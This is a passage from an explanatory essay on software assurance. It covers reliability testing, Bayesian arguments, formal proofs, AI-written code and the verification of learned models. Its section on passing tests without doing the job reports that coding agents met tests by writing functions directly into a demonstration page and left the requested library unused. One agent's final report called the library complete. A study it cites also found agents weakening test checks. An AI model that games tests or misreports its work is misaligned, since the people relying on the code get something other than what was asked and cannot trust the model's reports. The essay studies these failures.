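Voting among separately written versions would easily reach the target if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson had shown that their versions did not, and Butler and Finelli added that no practical experiment could establish independence for very reliable versions. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably not reveal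 the difference.

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the reliability requirement or giving up on measuring whether software meets it, and liked neither. Aviation's software standard takes the second option and calls for documented good practice instead, because its drafters found no method they trusted for estimating the probability of remaining errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice provides far less assurance than is needed.

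They preferred designs that rely less on software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety software. About 30,000 failure-free tests would support that rate with 95% confidence. Separate safety equipment has to provide the rest of the protection.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast, cheap computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are right, which more tests can't settle. Reliability requirements had also risen. The protection system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, whereas the limit for a newer proposed reactor was once in a billion.

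### Can evidence about the process fill the gap?

The 3/*p* bound is based only on the tests. The engineers may also know that experienced people wrote the specification, that reviewers searched the design for flaws and that the company's earlier products worked well. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. An observer states a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on what they already know, and updates it with the test results.

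In Littlewood and Strigini's model, an observer with no prior knowledge learns little from failure-free testing. After *t* hours without a failure, there is an even chance of running another *t* hours without one, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

A stronger prior works like extra testing time. In a simple version of their model, if an observer initially gives the program an even chance of running for *b* hours without failing, then after *t* failure-free hours of testing, the observer should give it an even chance of running for another *b* + *t* hours. If the goal is an even chance of a million failure-free hours and the team can test for only a thousand, the observer must already believe before testing that the program has an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failing.

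A company's record seldom justifies such a strong belief. If a development method has produced *n* products and all of them met their reliability targets, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, so the chance of falling short is about 8%. Few companies could show even ten successes, because the target may be too strict for anyone to confirm that the earlier products met it. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that engineers still couldn't agree on how reliable to consider a system whose developers had followed IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard.

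Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful, because airliners have an excellent safety record even though nobody tested their software for a billion hours. They use a different prior, the probability that the software contains no faults. They argue that if an engineer is 95% confident that it has none, *n* failure-free hours make it likely that the next 10*n* will also be failure-free.

The worst case shows how this works. If the program does have a fault, nobody knows the rate λ at which it causes failures. The probability of getting through the next 10*n* hours is

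(0.95 + 0.05e^(−11λ*n*)) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ*n*))

and this never falls below 96%, whatever λ is. A fault with a high rate would probably have shown itself during testing, and one with a low rate probably won't show itself in the next 10*n* hours either. But the worst case before any testing was already 95%, so almost all the confidence comes from the prior. A 4% chance of a catastrophic failure would also be far too high for an airliner, and the prior would need to be much stronger than 95% to make it acceptable.

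Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the testing further by starting with only the first year of a new aircraft type's service. Few aircraft will be flying then, so 100,000 safe hours might be enough instead of a billion, and 10,000 hours of testing could support that. The first year's experience then supports the second, when more aircraft are in service. This approach, which they call bootstrapping, depends on the future resembling the past, so a software update or a new kind of attack can undermine it. Koopman rejects bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and experience, but accepts it when there is a justified prior. Early passengers still take a greater risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is ethical if even the early risk is tolerable.

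The prior is still hard to justify. A figure such as 95% is somebody's judgement of the development process, and the National Academies warn that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software.

### What a proof adds and assumes

A formal proof is probably the strongest evidence available that a program has no faults of a given kind. In a machine-checked proof, people write the specification in mathematical notation, and a program, rather than a review team as in Cleanroom, checks every step of the reasoning. The result covers all inputs, so it needs no operational profile.

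In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two problems with proofs. A proof can contain a mistake, in which case it is no evidence of how often the program fails. They expected better tools to reduce this risk. The more fundamental problem is that a proof applies to a mathematical description of the program and its environment, which may not match reality. For example, a proof of the login routine could be flawless but depend on the assumption that the clock never goes backwards. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no example yet.

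A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code follow their specification, which means, among other things, that the kernel never crashes. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the tools. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by checking its output. The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel, which may have any number of faults.

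CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs in CompCert and ten other compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and checked whether the outputs differed.

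"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to compiler developers. The tests also found errors in CompCert, a compiler partly proved correct, but not in the parts that the proof covered. Some were in the unproved code that first reads a program. Others occurred because the mathematical model of the processor left out a limit on the size of numbers in instructions, so CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format. After repairs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no further case of CompCert producing wrong code. Every other compiler tested did produce wrong code.

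This is unusually good evidence for proof, because the same tests found errors in the corresponding parts of every other compiler. It doesn't provide a failure rate for ordinary use, since Csmith's programs look nothing like what people write. Comparing the compilers' outputs would also miss a mistake that all of them made in the same way.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three research systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to agree on the data even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs:

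| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server expected a whole request from each network read, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program if a signal interrupted it |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once |
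| The proved protocols | 0 | None |

The researchers spent over eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. This is impressive because mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The other bugs mostly came from false assumptions about the environment. One system, for instance, assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. In Jackson's terms, the proofs established that the code met the specification (S), but the assumptions about the environment (E) were wrong.

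The three systems were prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. Their results still suggest testing a proved system's specifications, connecting code and supporting scripts. These typically came to only a few hundred lines, far fewer than the operating system and other software that the proofs also relied on. Their testing tool detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding them, so this doesn't show how well it would do on a new system.

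A proof about a design gives less assurance than a proof about code. Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement, has a formal specification, but programmers usually write the software by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in such software and attributes them to the programmers' assumptions, though Antithesis sells testing and so has an interest in finding proof insufficient.

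None of these proofs comes with a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proofs and good practice are evidence for the probability that a program is perfect, and Bloomfield and Rushby need that probability as their prior. To estimate it, engineers would have to know how often a "proved" property turns out to be false in use, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting that information.

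## Do these checks still work when AI writes the code?

A program written by an AI model is ordinary software. The model's own behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, but its output is code, which people can specify, review and test like any other code. If a model writes the login routine, the account must still stay open when the fifth wrong password arrives exactly ten minutes after the first.

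Shaw argues that because generative AI works by statistical prediction, any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. This is true if all we know about a program is which model wrote it. But once the program exists, its text is fixed, and testing it or checking a proof about it doesn't depend on how it was written.

Process evidence loses more of its value. A team that switches models every few months has no long record of its methods producing good products, so it has to rely more on evidence from the product itself.

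### When the old program is the specification

Some of the most ambitious AI-written programs are rewrites of existing ones, partly because the old program shows the correct output. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI and the AI evaluation organisation METR, tests AI agents on such rewrites. The agent has to rebuild one of 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and compression tools, without seeing the source code or using the internet. It can run the original on any input, read the documentation and look at sample tests. Epoch AI describes the original program, documentation and tests together as a precise specification.

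The new program must produce exactly the same text as the original in every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, because otherwise it could store the right answers in a table. Scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the agent's version can't call it.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark in June. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none could rebuild the largest ones. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Newer models have come out since. Scores on Epoch's current leaderboard aren't comparable with the original ones because it leaves out the small programs and gives most attempts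 a larger budget.

The best-known result is a rebuild of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it, while Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for editing dates. The benchmark's rule doesn't count this as a solution, though Epoch reasonably calls it near-perfect. Someone deciding whether to accept the program would have to find out whether its users need that command.

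Passing every test would still leave a lot unchecked. The hidden tests come from the same sources as the visible ones, so they can expose a program that looks up stored answers but may miss behavior that the whole collection covers poorly. They compare only the program's output, so they don't check whether a programmer could understand or change the code. The original program's bugs can also become part of the specification, as with IBM's BIOS.

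Scott Chacon, a co-founder of the software company GitButler, used a much larger set of existing tests to rebuild Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. Git has over 42,000 tests in more than 1,400 scripts. In *Grit*, Chacon (2026) explains that he had many AI agents write a new version in the language Rust and keep working until the tests passed. This took a few months, on and off, and a few billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

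Grit passes over 99% of the suite according to the article, though the page's summary has it passing all of it. Chacon deliberately skipped some tests, such as those for email and importing projects from other systems. He also warns that nobody has used Grit for real work, and that it will probably do the wrong thing in places and may corrupt data. It is slow and has no Windows version. Over twenty years of use, people have found many of the original's faults in situations that no test covers, and the new version has faults of its own that nobody has found yet.

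Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026, he described a similar port that again used the existing tests as the standard. Anthropic owns Bun and sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the port looking successful.

Git's tests run its commands from outside, so they work whatever language the program is written in. Many other projects write their tests in the same language as the code, so porting the code means translating the tests too. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, 2026) had three coding agents translate the tests of 50 projects from C++ to Rust. The average mutation score, the share of small artificial faults that the tests catch, fell only slightly, from 56% to between 49% and 51%. But in 55% of projects the translated tests caught fewer faults than the originals, and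 in the worst case the score fell by nearly 70%. A team could therefore port its code, see every translated test pass, and not notice that its specification had become weaker.

### Can a model be isolated from the original code?

Clean-room reimplementation depends on the second programmer never having seen the original code. Compaq could ask its programmers whether they had, but an AI model may have been trained on the original, and its users usually can't check.

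This became a public dispute in March 2026 over chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a version he had rewritten with Claude. He also changed the licence from the LGPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code, to the more permissive MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence because he knew the old code well. Blanchard accepted that the rewrite had not been strictly separated from knowledge of the old code, but said that a comparison tool had found very little similarity between the two versions.

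Malus, a partly satirical website, advertises a solution to the separation problem. It says its AI systems read only the public documentation of an open-source package and write a specification, from which other AI systems write new code. This resembles Compaq's arrangement, but if the package is public, the systems that write the new code may well have trained on the package's code, even if it is kept out of their prompts.

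Low similarity to the original is useful evidence on the legal question of whether such a rewrite infringes copyright. The problem for assurance is that the model may fill a gap in the specification from memory, so its success is weaker evidence that the specification is complete than the success of Compaq's second programmer. Another programmer working from the same document might get stuck.

Epoch AI acknowledges that models may have memorised some of the programs in MirrorCode, most of which are open source, so it screened for memorised code. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

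### When tests are a poor specification

A test suite that developers wrote for one version of a program can fail another version that is also correct. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the code, and the benchmark runs tests from the project to decide whether the model succeeded.

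In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems its models often failed to solve, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, a test may call a new function by the name the original developer chose, so a correct solution fails if it uses another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't ask for.

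OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for models, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the 500. OpenAI also estimated in 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. OpenAI tests its own models on these benchmarks, so it benefits when people blame the benchmark for a failure. But anyone can check whether a problem's description mentions the function name that a test requires.

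These tests were not independent of the implementation, as a specification should be. The people who wrote them had already seen one solution, and the tests partly described that solution instead of what the software needed to do.

Tests can also accept code that experienced developers would reject. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel, reports one score that leaves out the quality of the design and another that includes it. The scores in Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, show how much difference this makes:

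| Model | Solved, ignoring design | Solved, with design included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest basic score (first column) and the lowest design score (second column). The design score depends on the judge's idea of good design, so another judge might rank the models differently. Still, a team that chose a model by its basic score would pick the one whose solutions most often failed on design.

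### Passing the tests without doing the job

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which accurate tests led agents away from what the researchers had asked for. Two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, were given a working data table for web pages. They had to rebuild it in a different framework as a library, so that other programmers could use its parts in their own pages. A library does nothing visible on its own, so the researchers ran their 222 tests of the table's behaviour on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

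In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests when the researchers later connected them to a page. The agents wrote their own unit tests, but these didn't cover the table's interactive behaviour.

In another twelve runs, the agents could run the 222 tests as they worked and see the names of those that failed, but they could not see the test code. Eleven of these runs ended with at least 221 tests passing. In seven of those, however, the agent had written functions such as sorting or column resizing directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was missing or unused.

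The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run that had passed all 222 tests, they switched off the library's resizing code, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in another run that had passed every test, but whose page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. Another agent's code passed 221 of the 222 tests but was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, so a programmer who wanted to reuse the table would have had nothing to reuse.

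An instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal" seemed to help only one of the agents. The Claude agent used its library properly in all three runs with the instruction, but in only one of three when the researchers removed it along with some other guidance. The GPT agent bypassed its library in both of the runs where it had the instruction and used the tests. In its third run, it never ran the tests, and it built a real library that passed 161 of them.

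The experiment covers one task and two agents, with three runs in each condition, so it can't show how common the problem is. The original table passed all the tests, so they weren't wrong, but they measured the behaviour of the page, and the researchers wanted a library. A second page, written by someone else and able to reach the functions only through the library, would have caught the problem. Chacon also wanted a library, and Git's tests only run commands. He had the commands built on top of the library, but the test results alone can't confirm that all the important code is in the library.

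### One model writing both code and tests

AI models that test their own code can repeat their own mistakes, as the reactor programmers would have done. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that when a model wrote tests after writing faulty code, the tests often repeated the fault, so the code passed. Their fault-detection rate was only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests the model wrote independently of the code.

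Pasternak and colleagues at the software company Code Metal got results that look much better. They removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. The agents could run the code while they worked.

| Who wrote the tests | Artificial faults caught | Average number of tests | Average lines of test code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 82% | 299 | 2,277 |
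| Cursor | 78% | 162 | 1,575 |
| Codex | 72% | 47 | 536 |
| The projects' developers | 62.5% | 263 | 1,485 |

The agents' lead was smaller on larger projects. On those with 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex did about as well as the developers. All the projects were open source, and Pasternak and colleagues point out that large companies often have better tests than these projects do.

A mutation score also measures only how well tests detect changes to the existing code, not whether the tests are right. Suppose a login routine should lock an account on the fifth wrong password but locks it on the sixth, and a model reads the code and writes a test that expects six. A mutant that changes the six to a five will fail the test and raise the mutation score, even though the mutant is the correct program.

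In a study of records from 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests, 11.1% of the runs ended with a faulty oracle still in place. In some of these, the agent's reasoning described the program's behaviour as an error, but the finished test still required that behaviour. In others, the agent weakened a check until it no longer tested what it was meant to. In 55.7% of the runs, the agent never tried to measure how much of the code its tests covered. These figures come from one agent, and others may behave differently.

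A team can reduce the risk by having a model write the tests from the specification before any code exists, or in a separate session without access to the code. If the specification is ambiguous, the code and the tests may still contain the same misreading. Using a different model for the tests may help, but two models may still make mistakes on the same cases, as Knight and Leveson's separate programmers did. Somebody who knows what the users need still has to work out at least the important expected results by hand.

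### What happens to review

AI lets developers write code faster than their colleagues can read it. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (July 2026) found that using AI tools was associated with about twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the program.

Suppose each member of a team used to review five changes a week and spend 20 minutes on each. If they now review ten in the same total time, each change gets ten minutes. At Fagan's preparation rate of 125 lines an hour, that is enough to read about 21 lines, just under Google's median change of 24. If the changes are also larger, reviewers have to skim or let the queue grow. Tests also add to the reading. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, Claude Code's tests averaged 2,277 lines, while the median project had 1,688 lines of code.

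An AI-written change can also be harder to question. A reviewer can ask a colleague why they chose a design. A model will give an explanation too, but it may not match the code. In one of the Microsoft runs, the agent's final report described the library as complete, although three of the four functions the researchers checked existed only in the demonstration page.

The reasons for a design often aren't in the code. Shaw describes several papers from a 2026 software architecture conference on attempts to use AI to work out a system's design from its code. The attempts mostly succeeded in finding the modules and their connections, but mostly failed to recover the ideas behind that structure. If nobody on the team made the design decisions, there may be no one to ask about them when the program needs to change.

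AI reviewers can do some of the reading, but they raise many false alarms and may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Teams could also limit how many changes each person submits, or require the person submitting a change to answer specific questions about it, as in Parnas and Weiss's active reviews. Either would reduce the speed that led teams to use AI.

### Can AI prove its own code correct?

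A machine-checked proof removes the need to trust the code's author, whether a person or a model. Code that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code.

The main obstacle to proving software correct used to be the work required, about 20 person-years for the seL4 kernel. A model can try thousands of proofs, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time because the proof checker rejects it.

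*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., September 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind that gives success rates. In it, models had to write both the code and the proof from formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps, 44% in Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, and 27% in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof. The tasks differed between languages, so the gaps don't only reflect how hard each language is. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, so these figures probably understate what they can do now. But most of the tasks were small programs, far from the size of an operating system kernel.

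The benchmark also supplied the specifications, which a checker can't judge. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a preprint about checking the reasoning of language models, makes this point about a system in which a model writes statements in Lean and then proves them. Lean checks the proofs, but nothing checks whether the statements are the right ones to prove.

For the login rule, a model might write the specification "a locked account refuses every password" and prove that the code satisfies it. A program that refuses everyone would also satisfy it. As with property-based tests, the person who reads the specification has to notice that it allows such a program.

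Reading a specification is usually less work than reading the code and the proof, so it is still a better use of a reviewer's time. The reviewer can also test the specification without a program, using cases with known answers, such as the earlier series of wrong passwords from 9:00 to 9:10. If the formal specification gives a different answer, the model has proved its code correct against the wrong rule.

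## Why is a learned system harder to check against a specification?

Suppose the website's owners stop counting failed logins and train a model to recognise strangers instead. For each attempt, the model receives the time of day, the distance from the customer's usual location, whether she has used the device before, the typing speed and the number of recent failures. It returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the attempt is more likely to be a stranger's, and the website refuses any attempt that scores above 0.5. The developers train the model on a million past attempts that the fraud staff have labelled "owner" or "stranger".

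The old rule admits anyone with the right password, including a stranger who stole it. The owners have good reason to want a model, which might detect that the stranger types differently from the real user and is in another country. But nobody can write down exactly how a stranger types, so the owners no longer have a table that gives the right response to every login attempt.

### From rules to examples

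The labels give the right answer only for the login attempts that have been labelled. For an unlabelled attempt, such as a customer logging in from a hotel at three in the morning on a new phone, a tester has no specification clause to consult. Some labels will also be wrong, because staff mostly learn of a break-in when a customer complains. A break-in that nobody noticed is labelled "owner", and training pushes the model towards admitting similar ones.

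Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which stands in for what the owners need. A common choice adds −ln *s* for a stranger's attempt with score *s*, and −ln(1 − *s*) for an owner's. A stranger who scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one who scores 0.1 adds 2.3. The developers minimise the average over all the examples, but a useless model can still have a good average. If one attempt in a thousand comes from a stranger, a model that admits everybody is right 99.9% of the time.

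Developers can weight the loss so that accepting a stranger counts for more than refusing a customer. Somebody then has to decide how many refused customers count as much as one break-in, and the average loss still doesn't show whom the mistakes affect. The model could refuse nearly every customer whose hands shake, because their typing is irregular, and the average loss would hardly change.

In the earlier login routine, one line of code handled the ten-minute window, and a reviewer could check that line against the matching clause of the specification. Even a small neural network has thousands of parameters, and most of them affect every score. No part of the network has its own specification, so a unit test has nothing to compare it with. Code coverage doesn't help either, because the program that runs a network usually does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a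 single test can run every line.

Repairs are also harder to contain. If the model keeps refusing customers who travel, the developers can retrain it with a few thousand more examples of travellers, but retraining may change any of its parameters. Suppose errors on 100,000 test attempts fall from 1,000 to 800. The new model may have corrected 200 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 500 and made 300 new ones. Comparing the two versions attempt by attempt would reveal the new errors, but only those in the test data.

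Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a supplier's new version of a language model can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's own code. Companies that build on someone else's model may therefore not know that a change has happened.

### The four conditions

A system can be checked against a specification only if the specification exists, is independent of the implementation, determines whether an output is right, and changes only through a controlled process. When labelled data serve as the specification for a learned system, they meet each of these conditions only partly.

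Specifications for learned systems exist, but they cover a finite number of inputs. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for verifying learned models, says it is often impractical, and perhaps impossible, to specify what a model should do when its inputs are images or text. For example, a programmer can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

To get an independent check, developers keep some of the labelled data out of training and use it as a test set. This is better than copying expected results from the model's output, but the test set comes from the same logs and fraud staff as the training data. If nobody notices a certain kind of break-in, it will be mislabelled in both sets. If the staff investigate only the attempts that the current model flags, the model also influences the labels used to test its successor.

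A tester can check one output against its label, but the standard for accepting the model is normally statistical, such as 99% of test attempts correct. If the model refuses a genuine customer, the tester can't report that error as a violation, because the standard allows a thousand errors in 100,000 attempts. The tester can only use the standard to pass or fail the model as a whole.

Developers can control changes to the data by keeping dated versions and recording who approved each one, but they can't control changes in the world it describes. Zhou distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. A popular new phone would cause data drift on the website. Concept drift would occur if criminals began connecting through computers in their victims' cities, because a nearby location would no longer be a good sign.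 The approved data would then describe customers and criminals as they used to be, much as Ariane 5's software carried assumptions from Ariane 4.

### Underspecification

Even if the labels are accurate and the world doesn't change, many different models can fit the same data. Suppose nearly all the customers in the website's logs used a familiar device near home, and nearly all the strangers used a new device far away. One model could rely on the device and another on the distance, and both could get 99% of the test attempts right. Their predictions would differ for a customer who travels with her own phone and for a thief next door with a new laptop. Neither case is common enough in the test set to show which model is better, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

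D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named this problem underspecification and argued that it is a main reason models perform worse than expected in use. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of them. A developer who chose the copy with the best score on ordinary photographs would have learned almost nothing about how well it handled pixelated ones.

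Nobody had specified how the classifier should treat pixelated images, so none of the copies had broken a rule. The login table also didn't cover password resets. When a specification for ordinary software has a gap like this, a programmer decides what the software should do, and others can read that decision in the code. In a learned system, training fills the gap partly by chance, and no line of code shows how it was filled.

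The same effect appears in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings of the kind used in training, the six copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

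The seed also affected error rates for different groups of speakers. On another set of recordings, error rates were highest for Black speakers, and the rates for this group differed by 4.68 points across the six copies. Someone who tested a single copy and calculated the usual margin of error would have reported an interval only 1.76 points wide.

All six copies started from identical parameters, so the differences arose during training. When Ginjala and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, 78% of the seed's effect on their main fairness measure remained. The order of the recordings is the most likely cause, though they didn't rule out tiny differences in the order in which the hardware added numbers. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on most measures. The quantity of speech alone doesn't explain this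 reduction, because the effect had grown between 100 and 460 hours of similar recordings. The study covers one family of models in English, and six copies give only a rough estimate of the spread.

A test result for a learned system is evidence about one trained copy. Developers can't expect two training runs on the same data to produce the same behaviour, as they can when compiling the same source code twice. This also makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations based on earlier medical-imaging studies to estimate how much more evidence researchers need to make such a claim when they account for the random seed.

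Stress tests, such as the pixelated photographs, reduce the problem by adding requirements that the original test set left out. The website's developers could collect logins by travelling customers and require a minimum score on those logins. But someone has to think of travellers first, as with the rows of the login table.

### Does machine learning break the V-model?

The V-model assumes that engineers can refine a broad statement of intent into a precise specification for each unit. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper on automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) quote Koopman's slogan for when this assumption fails, "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", and explain his argument in Bayesian terms. Rigorous engineering gives people a strong prior belief that a system is safe, which testing then supports or undermines. If machine learning removes the rigour, the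 prior has no basis. This loss is serious because the prior provided almost all the confidence in Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation for airliners.

Nolte and colleagues argue that machine learning is only one source of the difficulty. An automated car operates in an open environment, where its developers can't foresee every situation or predict what other drivers will do. Even if programmers wrote every line of the car's software by hand, someone would still have to decide what counts as safe behaviour in those situations. Nolte and colleagues separate these difficulties from those that learning introduces, such as judging whether the data are sufficient and correctly labelled, understanding a network's internal workings, and preventing a slight change in the input from causing a large change in the output.

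Several failures described earlier support the paper's arguments. Neither the wheel-pulse rule in the aircraft at Warsaw nor the door that admitted anyone who had borrowed a password contained a learned component. However, the paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors work for vehicle manufacturers, which would benefit if regulators accepted more of the established methods.

Testing a learned system in a closed environment helps to separate the two causes. The board game Go has complete rules, and anyone can work out who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to attack KataGo, a learned program that plays better than any person. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. An open environment can't explain this failure, or the differences between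 Ginjala and colleagues' six copies, which were all given the same recordings.

An open environment makes it hard to write down everything a system should do, and learning makes it hard to connect a written requirement to the part of the system responsible for it. An automated car has both problems.

Shaw puts more weight on tacit knowledge. What experts know but don't write down leaves only what she calls a "digital shadow" in the records that train a model. The operators at the chemical plant noticed smells that no instrument recorded, so no model trained on the plant's data could learn from them. The argument is weaker where the data do capture what experts respond to. People can recognise a face without being able to explain how, and a model can learn to do it from photographs. Learning is useful largely because it can capture some knowledge that nobody can put into a specification.

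Shaw also distinguishes the statistical basis of language models from the uncertainty engineers are used to, such as variation in sensors or input data. But her view that assurance can only be probabilistic is too strong for a trained network, as it is for finished code that a model has written. The network's parameters are fixed after training, and unless its designers add random choices, it gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences. People can prove statements about such a network if they can state them precisely.

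### What people can specify and prove

Engineers can often specify some properties of a learned system even when they can't specify the whole of its behaviour. Local robustness is the most widely studied. Alberti and colleagues define it for a model *f*, an input *x* and a distance ε:

for every *x′* with ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ ε, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

On the website, this could mean that the decision about a particular login must not change if the typing speed changes by up to 5%. The property has to be local. If it held around every possible input, a tester could get from any input to any other in steps smaller than ε without changing the decision, so the model would have to make the same decision for everyone. Robustness also doesn't make a decision right, since a model that refuses every customer is perfectly robust.

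Monotonicity requires an output to move in one direction as an input rises. For example, an extra failed login should never make an attempt look less suspicious. Engineers can also forbid certain outputs. The website's owners might require the model to refuse any attempt on an account that fraud staff have flagged, whatever the other inputs.

To prove such a property, a verification tool has to cover infinitely many inputs without trying them individually. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, and computes

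output = max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*)

We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation shows only that the output is at most 2. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. When *x* is at least *y*, the second term is zero, and when *x* is less than *y*, the first term is zero. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property for every input. But each split can double the number of cases, and a network with 300 units of this kind could in theory need 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools calculate tighter bounds so that they rarely have to split.

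Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the networks that seven such tools tried to verify. These are some of them:

| What the network does | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same class |
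| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten rules about particular situations |
| Estimates how long a mechanical part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity and limits on the estimate |
| Classifies small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
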